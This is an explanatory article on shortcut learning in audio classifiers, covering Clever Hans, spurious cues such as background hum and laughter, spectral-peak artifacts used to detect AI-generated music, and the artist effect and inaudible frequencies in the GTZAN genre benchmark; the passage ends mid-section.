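# Shortcut learning in audio classifiers: whether a high benchmark score shows that the model has learned the intended concept

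## What is a shortcut, and why can a good test score hide it?

An audio classifier is a program that takes a sound recording and returns a label, such as "applause", "dog" or "synthetic speech". Engineers build nearly all of them by machine learning. They collect recordings, label each one, and let a training procedure adjust a neural network until its outputs match the labels, without writing down what applause, for example, sounds like. The target concept is what they want the label to stand for. A cue is any property of the audio that helps to predict the label, whether or not they intended it to. Shortcut learning happens when the network gets the labels right by using a cue that merely accompanied the target concept in those recordings, such as the hiss of one microphone or the laughter of an audience that was also clapping. The network can still get an excellent score on the usual test.

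### From recording to label

A digital recording is a waveform, a long list of numbers that track the air pressure at the microphone. Most classifiers turn it into a spectrogram, a grid of time against frequency in which each cell holds the energy in one frequency band at one moment. *Interpretable and Frugal Learning Systems Employing Multiresolution Pyramids and Volterra Kernels* (2026) describes the usual steps. A Fourier transform splits short stretches of sound into frequencies, a bank of filters groups these into "mel" bands (spaced roughly the way people hear pitch), and a logarithm compresses the range. The classifier in *Distinguishing AI-Generated Music from Edited Audio as a Hard-Negative Robustness Task* (2026) uses spectrograms of a typical size, with 128 mel bands computed every 10 milliseconds over a ten-second clip, or about 128,000 numbers per clip.

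An encoder, the largest part of the network, then condenses the grid into a much shorter list of numbers, the features. Developers rarely train an encoder from scratch. For *AudioFM*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) pretrained theirs on about 1.68 million clips from AudioSet, a large collection of YouTube sound, without using any labels. The network received spectrograms with parts blanked out and had to match each gap with what belonged there. Someone with a particular task then adds a small classifier on top and trains it on labelled clips. Researchers call this a linear probe if the encoder stays frozen and the classifier is a single linear layer, and fine-tuning if the encoder changes too.

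For a clip *x* with label *y*, the network outputs a probability *p*(*y* | *x*). Training adjusts the network's settings to minimise the average of −log *p*(*y* | *x*) over the labelled clips, usually plus a penalty on complexity. That formula does not include the reason a label is right. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann et al., 2024) gives this as its first explanation of why models learn shortcuts: the task does not specify how to solve it, so the model can use any cue that raises the probability of the right label.

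Pretraining doesn't specify which concept the classifier should learn. Li and colleagues want a general encoder to keep fine detail, because what is secondary for one task may be central to another. That is sensible, but room noise can then remain in the features, and the small classifier can learn to use it. *SpurAudio* (2026), a benchmark that changes the background sounds between the labelled examples and the test clips, reports that large pretrained audio models still rely on the background.

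### The test set and the scores

Before training a model, researchers set aside part of the collection for testing. *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts* (Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes, 2026), for example, used 500 clips for each of five classes, with 80% for training, 10% for choosing settings and 10% for testing. The test clips form a matched test set. They are new to the model, but they come from the same collection as the training clips, so they share the same microphones, editing and accidental patterns.

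Five scores recur in this field:

- Accuracy is the share of all test clips that get the right label.
- Recall is the share of the clips in one class that the classifier finds.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of recall and precision, where precision is the share of the classifier's "applause" answers that really are applause.
- AUC (area under the curve) is the probability that a random target clip gets a higher score than a random other clip, so that 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing.
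- The equal error rate, which *Bona fide Cross Testing Reveals Weak Spot in Audio Deepfake Detection Systems* (2025) uses for detectors of fake speech, is the error rate at the threshold where false alarms and misses are equally frequent, so lower is better.

The choice of score matters most when the classes differ in size. One system tabulated in *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* (2022) detects only 10 of the 100 target samples in a set of 1,000 and raises no false alarms. Its accuracy is 91%, but its recall is 10% and its F1 score is 0.18. AUC and the equal error rate don't show how a classifier performs at a threshold fixed in advance. Switching between these five scores won't expose a shortcut, because all of them only compare outputs with labels.

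### Clever Hans

An old name for this problem is the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that Wilhelm von Osten, a mathematics teacher, exhibited in Germany at the start of the twentieth century. Hans answered questions in arithmetic, spelling and music by tapping a hoof, and was nearly always right. In his book *Clever Hans*, Oskar Pfungst describes testing the horse when nobody present knew the answer. With number cards, Hans tapped correctly in 98% of the tests when the questioner knew the number and in 8% when he did not. With sums, Hans was right in 29 of 31 tests when the questioner knew the answer and in 3 of 31 when he did not.

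Pfungst, a psychologist, then fitted the horse with large blinders. Hans got 6% right when he could not see the questioner, and 89% when the questioner stepped into view. He was responding to posture. People leaned forward slightly to watch the hoof and, without knowing it, jerked their heads up a tiny amount when the count reached the answer. Hans still answered when Pfungst turned his back, so he was not reading faces, contrary to some retellings. Finally, Pfungst gave the signal on purpose. He asked for 3 plus 4 but kept still until the fourteenth tap, and Hans tapped 14.

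Von Osten had tested his horse many times, but the cue was present in nearly every test. More tests of that kind would only have made it seem more likely that the horse could do arithmetic.

### Spurious correlations and shortcuts

A spurious correlation is a link between a cue and the label that comes from how the dataset was made and may not hold elsewhere. The cue becomes a shortcut only when a trained model relies on it. Getting right answers through a shortcut is also called the "Clever Hans effect".

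*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), the standard reference, illustrates the point with a toy experiment on images. A small network was trained to tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new images with the same layout, but dropped to guessing when position no longer went with shape. At least three rules would have worked on the images with the same layout: go by shape, go by position, or count white pixels (the moons were smaller). Testing on more of these images can't show which rule the network uses. The position rule would fail on a test set with shuffled positions, and the pixel-counting rule would fail on one with random sizes.

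Testing on held-out data from the same collection is not enough to detect a shortcut. Such a test catches overfitting because an overfitted rule works on the training data but fails on the held-out data, whereas a shortcut works on both and fails on data collected differently.

A network may rely on position even when it could use shape. According to Steinmann and colleagues, the spurious cue may be easier to learn or less noisy than the relevant one. Both seem plausible in audio, where a steady hum can run through every column of a spectrogram while applause varies with the hall and the crowd. Geirhos and colleagues add that the usual training objective encourages networks to stop learning once they have found a simple predictor. They also warn that collecting more data rarely removes the opportunity for a shortcut.

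### An invented example

Suppose, using made-up numbers, that a test set holds 1,000 clips of applause and 1,000 clips of other sounds. Most of the applause comes from one concert hall with a faulty cable, so an electrical hum runs through 950 of the applause clips (95%) but only 50 of the others (5%). The training data have the same proportions.

A model that responds only to the hum correctly labels 950 of the 1,000 applause clips and 950 of the 1,000 other clips, so its accuracy is 95%. Its other scores look just as good, with recall and F1 at 95%, AUC at 0.95, and an equal error rate of 5%.

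If half of the clips in each class contain the hum, the hum is independent of the label. The model then gets 500 of the applause clips and 500 of the others right, which is 50%, the same as tossing a coin. The result is the same for any fraction *q* of clips with the hum, as long as *q* is equal in both classes and the classes are the same size, because the model is right on *q* of the applause and 1 − *q* of the rest, which averages to a half.

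For comparison, another invented model responds only to clapping and is right 95% of the time, with or without the hum. A further invented model correctly identifies the class from the sound itself in the clearest 60% of clips and uses the hum in the other 40%.

| Invented model | Accuracy, matched test set | Accuracy, hum independent of label |
|---|---|---|
| Hum only | 95% | 50% |
| Clapping only | 95% | 95% |
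| Clapping where clear, otherwise hum | 98% | 80% |

The first two models get the same score on the matched test, and the mixed model scores higher than both, so anyone choosing by benchmark score would choose the mixed model. Real cases probably resemble the mixed model more often than the pure ones, which is a reason to be careful in describing exactly what a suspected shortcut is.

### Available, used, solely used

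When people say that a classifier "just detects the hum", they often conflate three claims: that the hum is available as a cue in the data, that the model uses it, and that the model uses nothing else.

Whether a shortcut is available depends on the dataset. Researchers can check by counting how often the cue occurs in each class, or by training a simple model on the cue alone and seeing whether it beats chance. Geirhos and colleagues recommend such baselines, and cite a model that answered questions about a film without receiving the film as input. A strong baseline shows that a model can score well on the benchmark without learning the target concept, but not that any other model did so.

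Bolaños and colleagues built a training set in which every dog clip also contained a clock and no other clip did, so the clock perfectly predicted the dog label. The model scored 0.791 on dog clips with clocks and 0.797 on dog clips without them, which gives no sign that it used the available cue. However, with about 50 dog clips in each test, a small effect could have gone unnoticed.

To show that a model uses a cue, a researcher has to change the cue, keep everything else as constant as possible, and find that the output changes. The same researchers trained a model on liquid sounds that always came with a woman's speech. Its score fell from 0.847 to 0.579 when the liquid clips in the test had no speech. The score is the average of recall on liquid clips and recall on all other clips. The other clips were identical in both tests, so the whole drop came from the liquid clips, where recall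 must have fallen by about 54 percentage points.

The experiment had a good control for two other explanations of the lower score: that liquid clips without speech might simply be harder, and that any change of conditions lowers scores. The second is called domain shift, a change in conditions between training and use that can hurt a model even when it uses no shortcut. A second model, trained on clips without the speech, scored 0.829 on both test sets, so the speechless clips were no harder in themselves. Pfungst had the same safeguard when the questioner stepped into view while the blinders stayed on, which showed that the horse had failed because the signal was missing, not because the harness was uncomfortable.

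To show that a model relies only on the cue, the model has to match its original performance when given the cue alone and fall to chance when given everything else. Many real shortcuts don't meet this standard. When Bolaños and colleagues trained a model on applause that always came with laughter, its score dropped from 0.943 to 0.868 on applause without laughter. By the same arithmetic, the model still recognised at least 73% of those applause clips, so it used something else as well as the laughter. That may not have been clapping, because 21 of the 30 applause clips whose labels the researchers checked also had crowd-related tags.

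In *How music listening programs can be easily fooled*, Sturm describes a system that sorted music into seven rhythms with 88% accuracy. Each rhythm in the dataset tended to have its own tempo, and after slight changes to the tempo of the test recordings, the system did no better than chance. It may have relied only on tempo, but the same drop would occur if tempo overrode other information that the system could have used. The evidence on the horse Clever Hans is more complete, because Pfungst showed both that Hans failed when he couldn't see the questioner and that a slight stoop, with no question asked, was enough to start him tapping.

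Geirhos and colleagues propose that, when nobody has done such tests, researchers should by default not credit a model with a high-level ability if shortcut learning would adequately explain its score. They adapted this from a rule in animal psychology. It is a reasonable rule about the burden of proof, but it is not evidence that a given model uses a given cue, let alone that it uses nothing else.

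### How cues get into audio data

Any of these routes can make a cue available:

- Device and room: one class comes mostly from one microphone or one room, as when patients record in a clinic and healthy volunteers at home.
- File format and level: one class went through a different compression format, or is louder.
- Editing and silence: somebody trimmed the clips of one class differently, which is a known worry with the silences in synthetic-speech data.
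- The same artist or speaker in training and test: the model can recognise the voice or the album instead of the class.
- Accompanying sounds: another sound tends to occur together with the target, like laughter with applause or wind with birdsong.

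## When is a cue a shortcut, and when is it part of the concept?

Audiences often laugh and clap together, so some recordings of applause also contain laughter. A person listening to a faint recording might reasonably use the laughter to work out what the other noise is. Whether laughter is a shortcut for a classifier depends on what the label "applause" will be used for.

### Who decides which cues are relevant?

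In *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, Steinmann and colleagues call a correlation spurious if it links the label to a feature that isn't relevant to solving the task in the intended way, even if the correlation is perfect.

This definition takes the set of relevant features as given, so somebody has to supply it. The running example is a program that sorts photographs into landbirds and waterbirds. For the same photographs, the water in the background is spurious if the user wants to sort birds by their bodies, but relevant if the user wants to sort them by habitat, in which case the birds' bodies are spurious.

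Steinmann and colleagues call the correlation between waterbirds and water "world-induced" because waterbirds spend more time near water. A "sampling-induced" correlation exists only because of how people collected the data, as when a photographer's signature appears only on the waterbird pictures. Few people would defend using the signature as a cue. There is more room for disagreement about world-induced correlations, because they exist outside the dataset, even though a dataset can exaggerate them.

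In music research, *The "Horse" Inside* (Sturm, 2016) calls a system a "horse" if it appears to solve a particular problem but does not. The label therefore depends on which problem the system is meant to solve. Clever Hans was extremely good at detecting small head movements, and he was a "horse" in Sturm's sense only because people had set him arithmetic. To define the problem, Sturm asks for a use case that specifies the music, the form of recording, the descriptions the system may return, and what counts as success. For the song-recognition app Shazam, success might mean naming the right song from ten seconds of noisy audio or selling more music, and a system could do one without the other.

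### Construct validity

*Validity in Music Information Research Experiments* (Sturm and Flexer, 2023) applies four kinds of validity from a standard reference on experiments to BALLROOM, a collection of 698 dance-music excerpts with eight labels such as "Waltz". The paper's seven simple models got between 66% and 72% of the test labels right, compared with 12% or 13% for random guessing.

- Statistical conclusion validity: is the difference larger than chance would produce? Here it clearly is.
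- Internal validity: what caused it? The models may have recognised rhythm, but they also depended on tempo, like the seven-rhythm system that Sturm tested with slight tempo changes.
- Construct validity: does the experiment measure what the experimenter means to measure, in this case the ability to recognise rhythm?
- External validity: does the finding hold for other recordings, people and settings?

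Construct validity matters most for shortcuts. Sturm and Flexer explain it with blood pressure. A doctor could measure the pressure directly with a device inside a vein, but usually presses on the vein from outside and listens for when the blood stops flowing. Doctors can trust this indirect reading because the physics of liquids in closed systems connects it to the pressure inside. Accuracy on BALLROOM is also an indirect measure, but nothing comparable connects it to recognizing rhythm. The labels could mean the rhythm, the type of dance, or the tempo that competition rules require for that dance.

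### Wind, laughter and tempo

One way to apply this is to imagine clips that contain the cue but not the target concept, or the concept but not the cue, and ask which of the two the user would want the classifier to detect.

Bolaños and colleagues treat wind as a spurious context for birds. An ecologist who counts bird calls to check whether a population is shrinking would agree, because a classifier that used wind would report extra birds on windy days and miss some on still mornings. The same cue might help an archivist who wants to find outdoor nature recordings in a mixed collection, since a windy clip should be included even if it has no bird in it.

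Whether laughter is a shortcut or part of the concept also depends on what the classifier is used for. A television editor looking for the moments when a comedy audience reacted well would want a clip with loud laughter and no clapping, but someone measuring how long concert audiences clap after each piece would not.

Tempo is closer to the concept than either of these. According to Sturm and Flexer, dance competition rules put a Viennese waltz at 174 to 180 beats per minute. A competition organiser has to reject one at 140, so for that use tempo is part of what the label means, though not all of it, because a band can play a march at 176. For a listener who wants music with a waltz rhythm, a recording at 140 is still a waltz, and a classifier that rejects it because of its tempo is wrong.

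A classifier can give the wrong weight even to a welcome cue. The right weight depends on how common the cue is in clips with the target compared with clips without it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that wind is present in 60% of an archive's bird clips and 40% of its other clips. The presence of wind then multiplies the odds of a bird by 1.5, which is modest evidence. In the training set that Bolaños and colleagues built to plant this shortcut, wind is present in every bird clip and no others, so the same ratio is infinite and wind alone is enough to label every clip. A classifier that learns this weight relies on wind too heavily even for the archivist's purposes.

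Developers could abuse the idea that a classifier's intended use determines whether a cue is a shortcut. For example, if a bird detector turns out to respond to wind, its developer could claim that it was always meant to detect habitats. Success criteria guard against this only if someone writes them down before the test. Users also need to know about the narrower concept, because most of them will take a label like "bird" literally.

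### Spectral peaks in AI-generated music

Services such as Suno and Udio turn a text prompt into a finished song. *The AI music arms race* (2025), which presents a dataset of 30,000 recordings, lists content identification, copyright enforcement and music recommendation as reasons to distinguish these songs from human ones. These uses may not all require a classifier to learn the same concept.

*A Fourier Explanation of AI-music Artifacts* (Afchar, Meseguer-Brocal and colleagues, 2025) identifies a cue that separates AI-generated from human-made music almost perfectly in several tests and has nothing to do with melody, lyrics or style. The cue comes from the last stage of many generators. They first produce a compact sequence of numbers, perhaps 150 steps per second, which a network called a decoder expands into tens of thousands of audio samples per second through several upsampling layers.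 A layer with stride *k* inserts *k* − 1 zeros between neighbouring values and then smooths the result with a short learned filter.

The zeros are what cause the trouble. Take a signal *x* with *r* values per second. Its spectrum is

*X*(*f*) = Σₙ *x*[*n*] · exp(−2πi *f n* / *r*).

Replacing *f* with *f* + *r* multiplies each term by exp(−2πi *n*), which is 1, so the spectrum repeats every *r* hertz. The repeats normally don't matter, because a signal with *r* values per second only represents frequencies up to *r*/2.

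After the layer has inserted the zeros, there are *kr* values per second, and the old value *x*[*n*] sits at position *kn*. The new spectrum is

*V*(*f*) = Σₙ *x*[*n*] · exp(−2πi *f* · *kn* / (*kr*)) = *X*(*f*).

The spectrum is the same function as before, but the new signal represents frequencies up to *kr*/2, so some of the repeats are now part of the sound. A peak at 0 Hz reappears at *r*, 2*r* and so on, up to *kr*/2. For example, with a stride of 4, the constant signal 1, 1, 1 becomes 1, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, which is a train of pulses containing a tone at the old rate *r*.

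The spectrum usually has a peak at 0 Hz, because the 0 Hz component is the signal's average value, and common network operations (adding constants, setting negative values to zero) push that average away from zero. The learned filter then multiplies the spectrum by a smooth curve, which changes the heights of the peaks. A filter with only a few adjustable numbers is unlikely to remove them all, and later layers copy the surviving peaks again.

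For example, the decoder in the 48 kHz version of EnCodec, an open network for compressing and reconstructing audio, has strides of 8, 5, 4 and 2, which together multiply the rate by 320. The first layer therefore receives 48,000 / 320 = 150 values per second, the second receives 150 × 8 = 1,200, and the third receives 1,200 × 5 = 6,000. With its stride of 4, the third layer copies its 0 Hz peak to 6,000 Hz and 12,000 Hz. Across all four layers, peaks can occur at every multiple of 150 Hz from 0 to 24,000 Hz, a total of 161 positions.

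This calculation uses neither the training data nor the learned weights. To test whether they affect the peaks, Afchar and colleagues trained another open codec, DAC, four times with the same architecture: twice on one music collection with different random starting points, and once on each of two other collections. The peaks appeared in the same places every time, with slightly different heights, except that the upper range was missing in the model trained on low-rate audio.

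The same reasoning applies to speech. *Tracing Decoder Artifacts for Compact Synthetic Speech Screening* (2026) derives a possible peak at 5,512.5 Hz for the voice-cloning system OpenVoice, whose third upsampling layer receives 5,512.5 values per second. Some speech decoders instead predict a spectrum and convert it into a waveform, so the positions of any peaks also depend on that conversion.

### "AI-generated" or "made by this kind of decoder"?

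Afchar and colleagues' detector is simple. It averages the spectrum over a whole track so that individual notes blur together, subtracts the smooth background, and feeds the remaining peaks to a linear classifier (logistic regression).

In the first test, the "synthetic" tracks were human recordings that the researchers had run through one of three open models. The detector flagged between 99.68% and 99.97% of them, depending on the model, and correctly classified 99.87% of the originals. This is a strong control because both classes contain the same compositions and performances, so the traces of the reconstruction must be enough to tell them apart. The result also means that the detector labels human music "synthetic" nearly every time the music has been through a decoder it was trained on.

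The second test used commercial songs. After training on Suno v3.5 and one version of Udio, the detector caught 100% of new songs from both. It also caught at least 99.9% of songs from two older Suno versions that were absent from its training data, but only 39.83% from another version of Udio. Afchar and colleagues suspect that Udio changed its architecture between versions, but they can't check because the system is closed. SpecTTTra, a much larger network, reportedly caught 96% of the songs from that other Udio version, so they did contain other usable cues.

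The table puts these results next to two possible target concepts. Its last row is an inference from the derivation, not a test result.

| Recording | Did AI compose it? | Did a neural decoder produce the audio? | Detector's likely answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary human recording | No | No | Human |
| Human recording after a familiar neural codec | No | Yes | AI-generated |
| Generated song, familiar decoder | Yes | Yes | AI-generated |
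| Generated song, unfamiliar decoder | Yes | Yes | Often human |
| AI-written song that people perform and record | Yes | No | Human |

The detector's answers match the concept "made by a decoder like those in the training data", but they don't fully match either of the other two concepts. For a platform that wants to find unedited uploads from known generators, that concept is a good one and the peaks are a legitimate cue. The derivation connects the peaks to their cause, as physics does for blood pressure measurements. In a dispute over who wrote a song, the same peaks are a shortcut. The link between neural decoders and AI composition also depends on current engineering. If streaming services started to compress ordinary music with neural codecs, human songs could carry such peaks too.

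Other cues fail in all of these uses. *ArtifactNet* (Oh, 2026) describes an early version of a detector that flagged 98.7% of human-made tracks in MP3 format as AI-generated, apparently because it mistook the marks of MP3 compression for those of a generator. Training on four file formats of every track largely fixed this. Oh attributes the remaining signal mainly to a lossy compression step that current generators share, and makes no claim about future generators.

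### Results from 2026

*MUSEBENCH* (Liu, Meerza and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 detectors on 361,166 tracks, including AI tracks from ten generators. The researchers produced most of the AI tracks from text descriptions of the human ones, so that detectors could not rely on differences in style. The decoder-peak detector had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on each class) of 97.6%. Five spectrogram-based neural networks scored about 99.5% or more.

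The order changed on 8,672 human tracks from a different archive. The peak detector correctly labelled 94.4% of them as human, compared with 79.8% for the best of the five networks and less than 60% for the other four. Yet several of the networks stayed above 95% balanced accuracy on many generators that the researchers had left out of training, where the peak detector was erratic. The networks would produce these results if they had learned to recognise this benchmark's human recordings and call everything else AI-generated. Domain shift could also explain their errors on unfamiliar human music, and these tests don't separate the two explanations. The peak detector tends to mistake AI-generated music for human music, which would happen if it answers "human" whenever it finds no familiar peaks. Liu and colleagues also warn that its good score on human music may partly reflect a bias towards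 that answer.

All of these figures are for unaltered audio. The peak detector's accuracy falls sharply after some ordinary kinds of editing, as Afchar and colleagues had anticipated. In *Improved Robustness in AI-Generated Music Detection* (2026), Dugelay, Barand and colleagues redesigned it to withstand one kind of alteration. On songs from Suno v5, a newer version than any in MUSEBENCH, the new detector had an F1 score of 0.998 on unaltered audio and 0.986 on altered audio. The earlier design reached only 0.675 on the altered audio, even after training on altered examples. Protection against other alterations is partial or untested. The redesign doesn't broaden the concept either, since Dugelay and colleagues state that their detector does not generalise to other generators and that developers have to retrain it for each new architecture. The published research also describes only part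 of what is in use, because the streaming company Deezer runs a detector with further layers, whose results can differ considerably, as Afchar and colleagues note on their code page, *AI-Music Detection* (2025).

Works that mix human and AI contributions are harder to judge. Liu and colleagues had a generator remix human compositions, and the peak detector missed 36.8% of the results. They suggest that human material dilutes the traces. That explanation seems incomplete, because the generator appears to have produced all of each remix, so its decoder should have left traces throughout. It also isn't clear that "AI-generated" is the right label for such a song. Dugelay and colleagues warn that a yes-or-no answer can unfairly penalise legitimate hybrid work, and want clear communication about which forms of AI involvement a detector flags.

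Another option is to detect synthetic songs from features of the music itself, as *Beyond Artifacts* (2026) proposes. Liu and colleagues list some candidates, such as sung syllables that form no words and piano passages with more than ten notes at once. These features are still only correlated with AI composition, since a person with a sequencer can also write an eleven-note piano chord.

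## Did music genre classifiers learn genre?

Much of the early work on shortcuts in audio studied programs that name the genre of a short piece of music. For years, the most common public test for them was GTZAN, a collection Tzanetakis and Cook introduced in 2002. It holds 1,000 half-minute clips, 100 each of blues, classical, country, disco, hip hop, jazz, metal, pop, reggae and rock. Accuracy on it rose from around 60% in the original paper to about 91% for some systems in 2014, which looked like steady progress towards recognising genre.

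### What was in GTZAN

The GTZAN collection came without a list of artists or titles. *The GTZAN dataset* (Sturm, 2013) found 100 publications that had used the collection to evaluate systems. Outside Sturm's own work, only five showed any sign that someone had listened to the music, and one of those five reported that no artist seemed to appear twice.

Sturm tried to identify every clip. An automatic fingerprinting service recognised 606 of them, and he traced most of the others by hand, which left 81 unknown. The clips came from at most 329 artists. All 100 blues clips came from nine artists, and more than a third of the reggae clips were by Bob Marley. He also listened to the whole collection and catalogued its other faults.

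| Fault | Count |
|---|---|
| Exact repetitions of another clip | 50 |
| Other repetitions of the same recording | 21 |
| Different versions of the same song | 13 |
| Mislabelled clips | 93 |
| Clips with static, clipping, skips or similar damage | at least 15 |

Sturm used listeners' tags from the music site last.fm to decide which clips had the wrong label. He pooled the tags for each GTZAN genre and kept the most common ones. He counted a clip as mislabelled if its own tags had very little in common with those of its genre, or if they fitted another genre about as well or better. For example, the pop clips include a hymn by the South African choir Ladysmith Black Mambazo, whose top tags were "african", "world" and "southafrica". Because this method defines "pop" by the clips in GTZAN's pop folder, it finds clips that are unlike the others there, and a musicologist might draw up a different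 list.

Sturm estimated that a system giving every clip its most fitting label would score only about 94.5%. A higher score could mean that the system was reproducing the collection's labeling mistakes.

### The artist effect

The repeated artists mattered more than the repeated clips. Researchers usually split GTZAN at random, so when a Bob Marley song was in the test set, the training set contained other Bob Marley songs. A system could match the voice, the band or the sound of the studio and label the song reggae without learning anything that reggae by different musicians has in common. This is called the artist effect, or the album effect when the songs come from the same album.

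Pampalk, Flexer and Widmer introduced the artist filter in 2005 as a remedy. It puts all songs by one artist on the same side of the training/test split. Two years later, in *A Closer Look on Artist Filters for Musical Genre Classification*, Flexer showed that omitting the filter inflated accuracy and favoured some methods over others. Systems that modelled individual songs lost their apparent advantage over systems that modelled whole genres once the filter was applied. This is probably because a song-by-song comparison can match a test song to a single training song from the same album, whereas a genre model blends that training song with all the others.

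Sturm measured the effect on GTZAN with five systems. Three were simple classifiers that shared the same features, mostly summaries of timbre. The first copied the labels of the most similar training clips, and the other two chose the genre whose average features were closest to the clip's, using different measures of distance. The last two systems, SRCAM and MAPsCAT, had some of the highest published scores. Sturm trained each system on one half of the collection and tested it on the other.

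When Sturm removed 68 repetitions and 2 distorted clips, accuracy barely changed for four of the systems. It fell from about 63% to 60% for the similarity-based system, which makes sense because an exact copy in the training set is the closest possible match. The artist filter lowered the accuracy of all five, by 7 percentage points for one of the simple systems and by 25 for MAPsCAT. With both corrections, SRCAM lost 22 points, more than a quarter of its accuracy.

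Sturm's results contradict the argument, made by reviewers of his work, that comparisons on GTZAN were still fair because every system faced the same faults. On the random split, MAPsCAT was significantly better than all three simple systems, but with the artist filter he could no longer distinguish it from two of them. SRCAM remained the best of the five and did particularly well on classical music, but it still labelled a horn concerto by Richard Strauss as disco and Led Zeppelin's "The Song Remains the Same" as classical.

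The artist filter also made the training data less varied, because each system now trained on blues tracks by four or five musicians instead of up to nine. That alone could lower accuracy, even for a system that never relied on recognising artists, so these drops are harder to interpret.

### Sounds nobody can hear

An artist filter can show that a system benefits from something that songs by the same artist share, but not what it is. *Analysing Scattering-Based Music Content Analysis Systems* (Rodríguez-Algarra, Sturm and Maruri-Aguilar, 2016) looked for the cue used by a family of systems with reported accuracies of 81% to 91% on GTZAN.

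Most of these systems used the scattering transform. A bank of filters splits the music into 85 frequency bands, and the program tracks the energy in each. First-order features are smoothed versions of these energies. Second-order features add the output of another bank of filters, which measures how quickly the energy in each band fluctuates. A support vector machine then chooses the genre by comparing each new clip with stored training examples.

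The researchers first examined the code and found that 12 of the 85 bands were centred below 20 Hz, roughly the lower limit of human hearing. The classifier therefore received information that no listener could use, and the researchers ran three experiments to test whether this mattered.

They first removed 70 repeated or distorted clips and split the rest so that no artist appeared in both the training and test sets. With first-order features, accuracy fell from 79% to 55%.

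Next they replaced the support vector machine with a decision tree, which tests one feature at a time and is much easier to inspect. They trained a separate tree on each first-order feature. Results on the two splits differed most clearly for features from bands near or beyond the limits of hearing. A tree given only the 12 inaudible bands got 60.4% right on the random split, close to what Tzanetakis and Cook had originally reported for their system. When the artists were separated, it got 22.5%, compared with 10% for guessing. So the inaudible bands helped predict genre on the random split, but were much less useful for unfamiliar artists.

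Finally, they returned to the support vector machines and filtered most of the sound below 20 Hz out of the test clips. They checked that they could not hear the difference. The table gives the percentage accuracy before and after filtering, and includes one system based on an ordinary mel spectrogram.

| Features | Random split | Random split, filtered | Artists separated | Artists separated, filtered |
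|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mel spectrogram | 78.0 | 39.2 | 53.3 | 30.1 |
| First-order scattering | 79.2 | 31.6 | 55.0 | 22.4 |
| Second-order scattering | 88.0 | 50.8 | 66.5 | 44.5 |
| Time-frequency scattering | 87.2 | 62.4 | 68.5 | 55.1 |

These drops show that the systems' answers depended on inaudible sound. It is less clear how much of their accuracy came from using that sound as a clue to genre, because domain shift could also explain the drops. The features are logarithms, so removing nearly all the energy from a band produces extreme values that may not have appeared in the training data. The classifier uses distances across all features at once, so a few extreme values can make a clip look unlike every stored example.

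There is weak evidence that this happened. With the artists separated, the tree scored only 22.5% from the inaudible bands, yet filtering them out lowered the first-order support vector machine's score by 32.5 points. The comparison is loose, because the two classifiers work differently and low bands might be more useful when combined with others. Training a second model on filtered music would help settle this, much like the control that Bolaños and colleagues used for liquid sounds and speech.

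With the artists separated and the low frequencies filtered out, the time-frequency system still got 55% right, more than five times the chance level. It had therefore also learned something audible that carried over from one set of artists to another, though these experiments don't show whether that was genre.

### Giving one model both tests

Sturm's artist filter changed the training data and the test data together. Rodríguez-Algarra, Sturm and Dixon, in *Characterising Confounding Effects in Music Classification Experiments through Interventions* (2019), designed a procedure that avoids this, called the regulated bootstrap:

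1. For each genre, draw 100 training clips at random, returning each clip to the pool after drawing it. Some clips come up more than once, so about 63 different ones end up in the training set.
2. Train a system on these clips and test it on the clips that never came up.
3. Test the same system again, but only on clips by artists who do not appear in the training set.

For a genre with few artists, such as blues, a random draw almost never leaves enough clips for the last step. The procedure then sets aside artists at random until they supply at least ten clips, and draws the training clips from the remaining artists.

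The researchers repeated this 40 times with 12 sets of features and 8 learning algorithms, which gave 3,840 trained systems. Average recall across the genres fell by 8.5 points when they removed the familiar artists from the test. Only 12.8% of the scores stayed the same or rose. When they instead removed the same number of clips at random, about 54% did, so the smaller test set did not cause the drop.

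A straight line described the relationship between the two scores fairly well:

score on new artists ≈ 0.712 × ordinary score + 0.034

For example, a system that scored 0.60 on the ordinary test would be expected to score about 0.46 on new artists. The best systems deviated somewhat from this line. The average loss of 8.5 points is at the low end of the range Sturm found, perhaps because both tests now used the same training data, and perhaps because many of these systems were weak. The researchers had deliberately left them untuned to get a wide range of scores. The loss varied by genre. Recall for blues fell by 19 points, more than half its value, while metal and classical lost less than a tenth of theirs.

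Both tests were also run on each system with the sound below 20 Hz filtered out. On the ordinary test, systems with scattering features lost between 41% and 57% of their average recall, while systems with other features lost no more than 4%. These small losses suggest that the filter did little damage to the audible music, but they don't rule out the problem of extreme values, which would affect only the features that include the low bands.

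Very deep bass may be a legitimate part of some genres, but this probably doesn't explain the drop in recall. Recall fell by only 5.5% for hip hop, the most obvious example of such a genre, compared with 37% for jazz. Rodríguez-Algarra and colleagues also filtered the clips that the systems had trained on, and recall on those fell by 28 points. They suggest that the systems often used low frequencies, or something related such as the overall energy level, to recognise particular recordings from their training data.

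With scattering features, removing familiar artists and low frequencies together lowered performance by less than the sum of the two separate drops, so the two cues seem to overlap. This overlap would make sense if songs by the same artist tend to share recording conditions, and it supports the idea that part of the artist effect comes from the production rather than the musicians' style.

Contrary to what earlier studies might suggest, filtering out the inaudible low frequencies changed the ranking of the systems much more than removing familiar artists did. The researchers compared the rankings before and after each change using Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. It was 0.91 after removing familiar artists and 0.52 after filtering. With first- and second-order scattering features combined, filtering moved naive Bayes, a simple algorithm,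 from second-worst to best. A researcher using GTZAN to choose an algorithm might therefore have picked a different one depending on whether those frequencies were present.

This procedure's designers acknowledge that it measures only the effect of cues that somebody already suspects. They also noted that recent publications still used GTZAN as a benchmark, six years after Sturm catalogued its faults.

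### Tempo in place of rhythm

Tempo, unlike inaudible rumble, can be part of a label's meaning, as it is for the organiser of a dance competition. In *The "Horse" Inside*, Sturm examines in detail the kind of dance-music system whose accuracy collapsed after slight changes of tempo. The creators of BALLROOM, the system's dataset, wanted systems to learn repeated rhythmic patterns.

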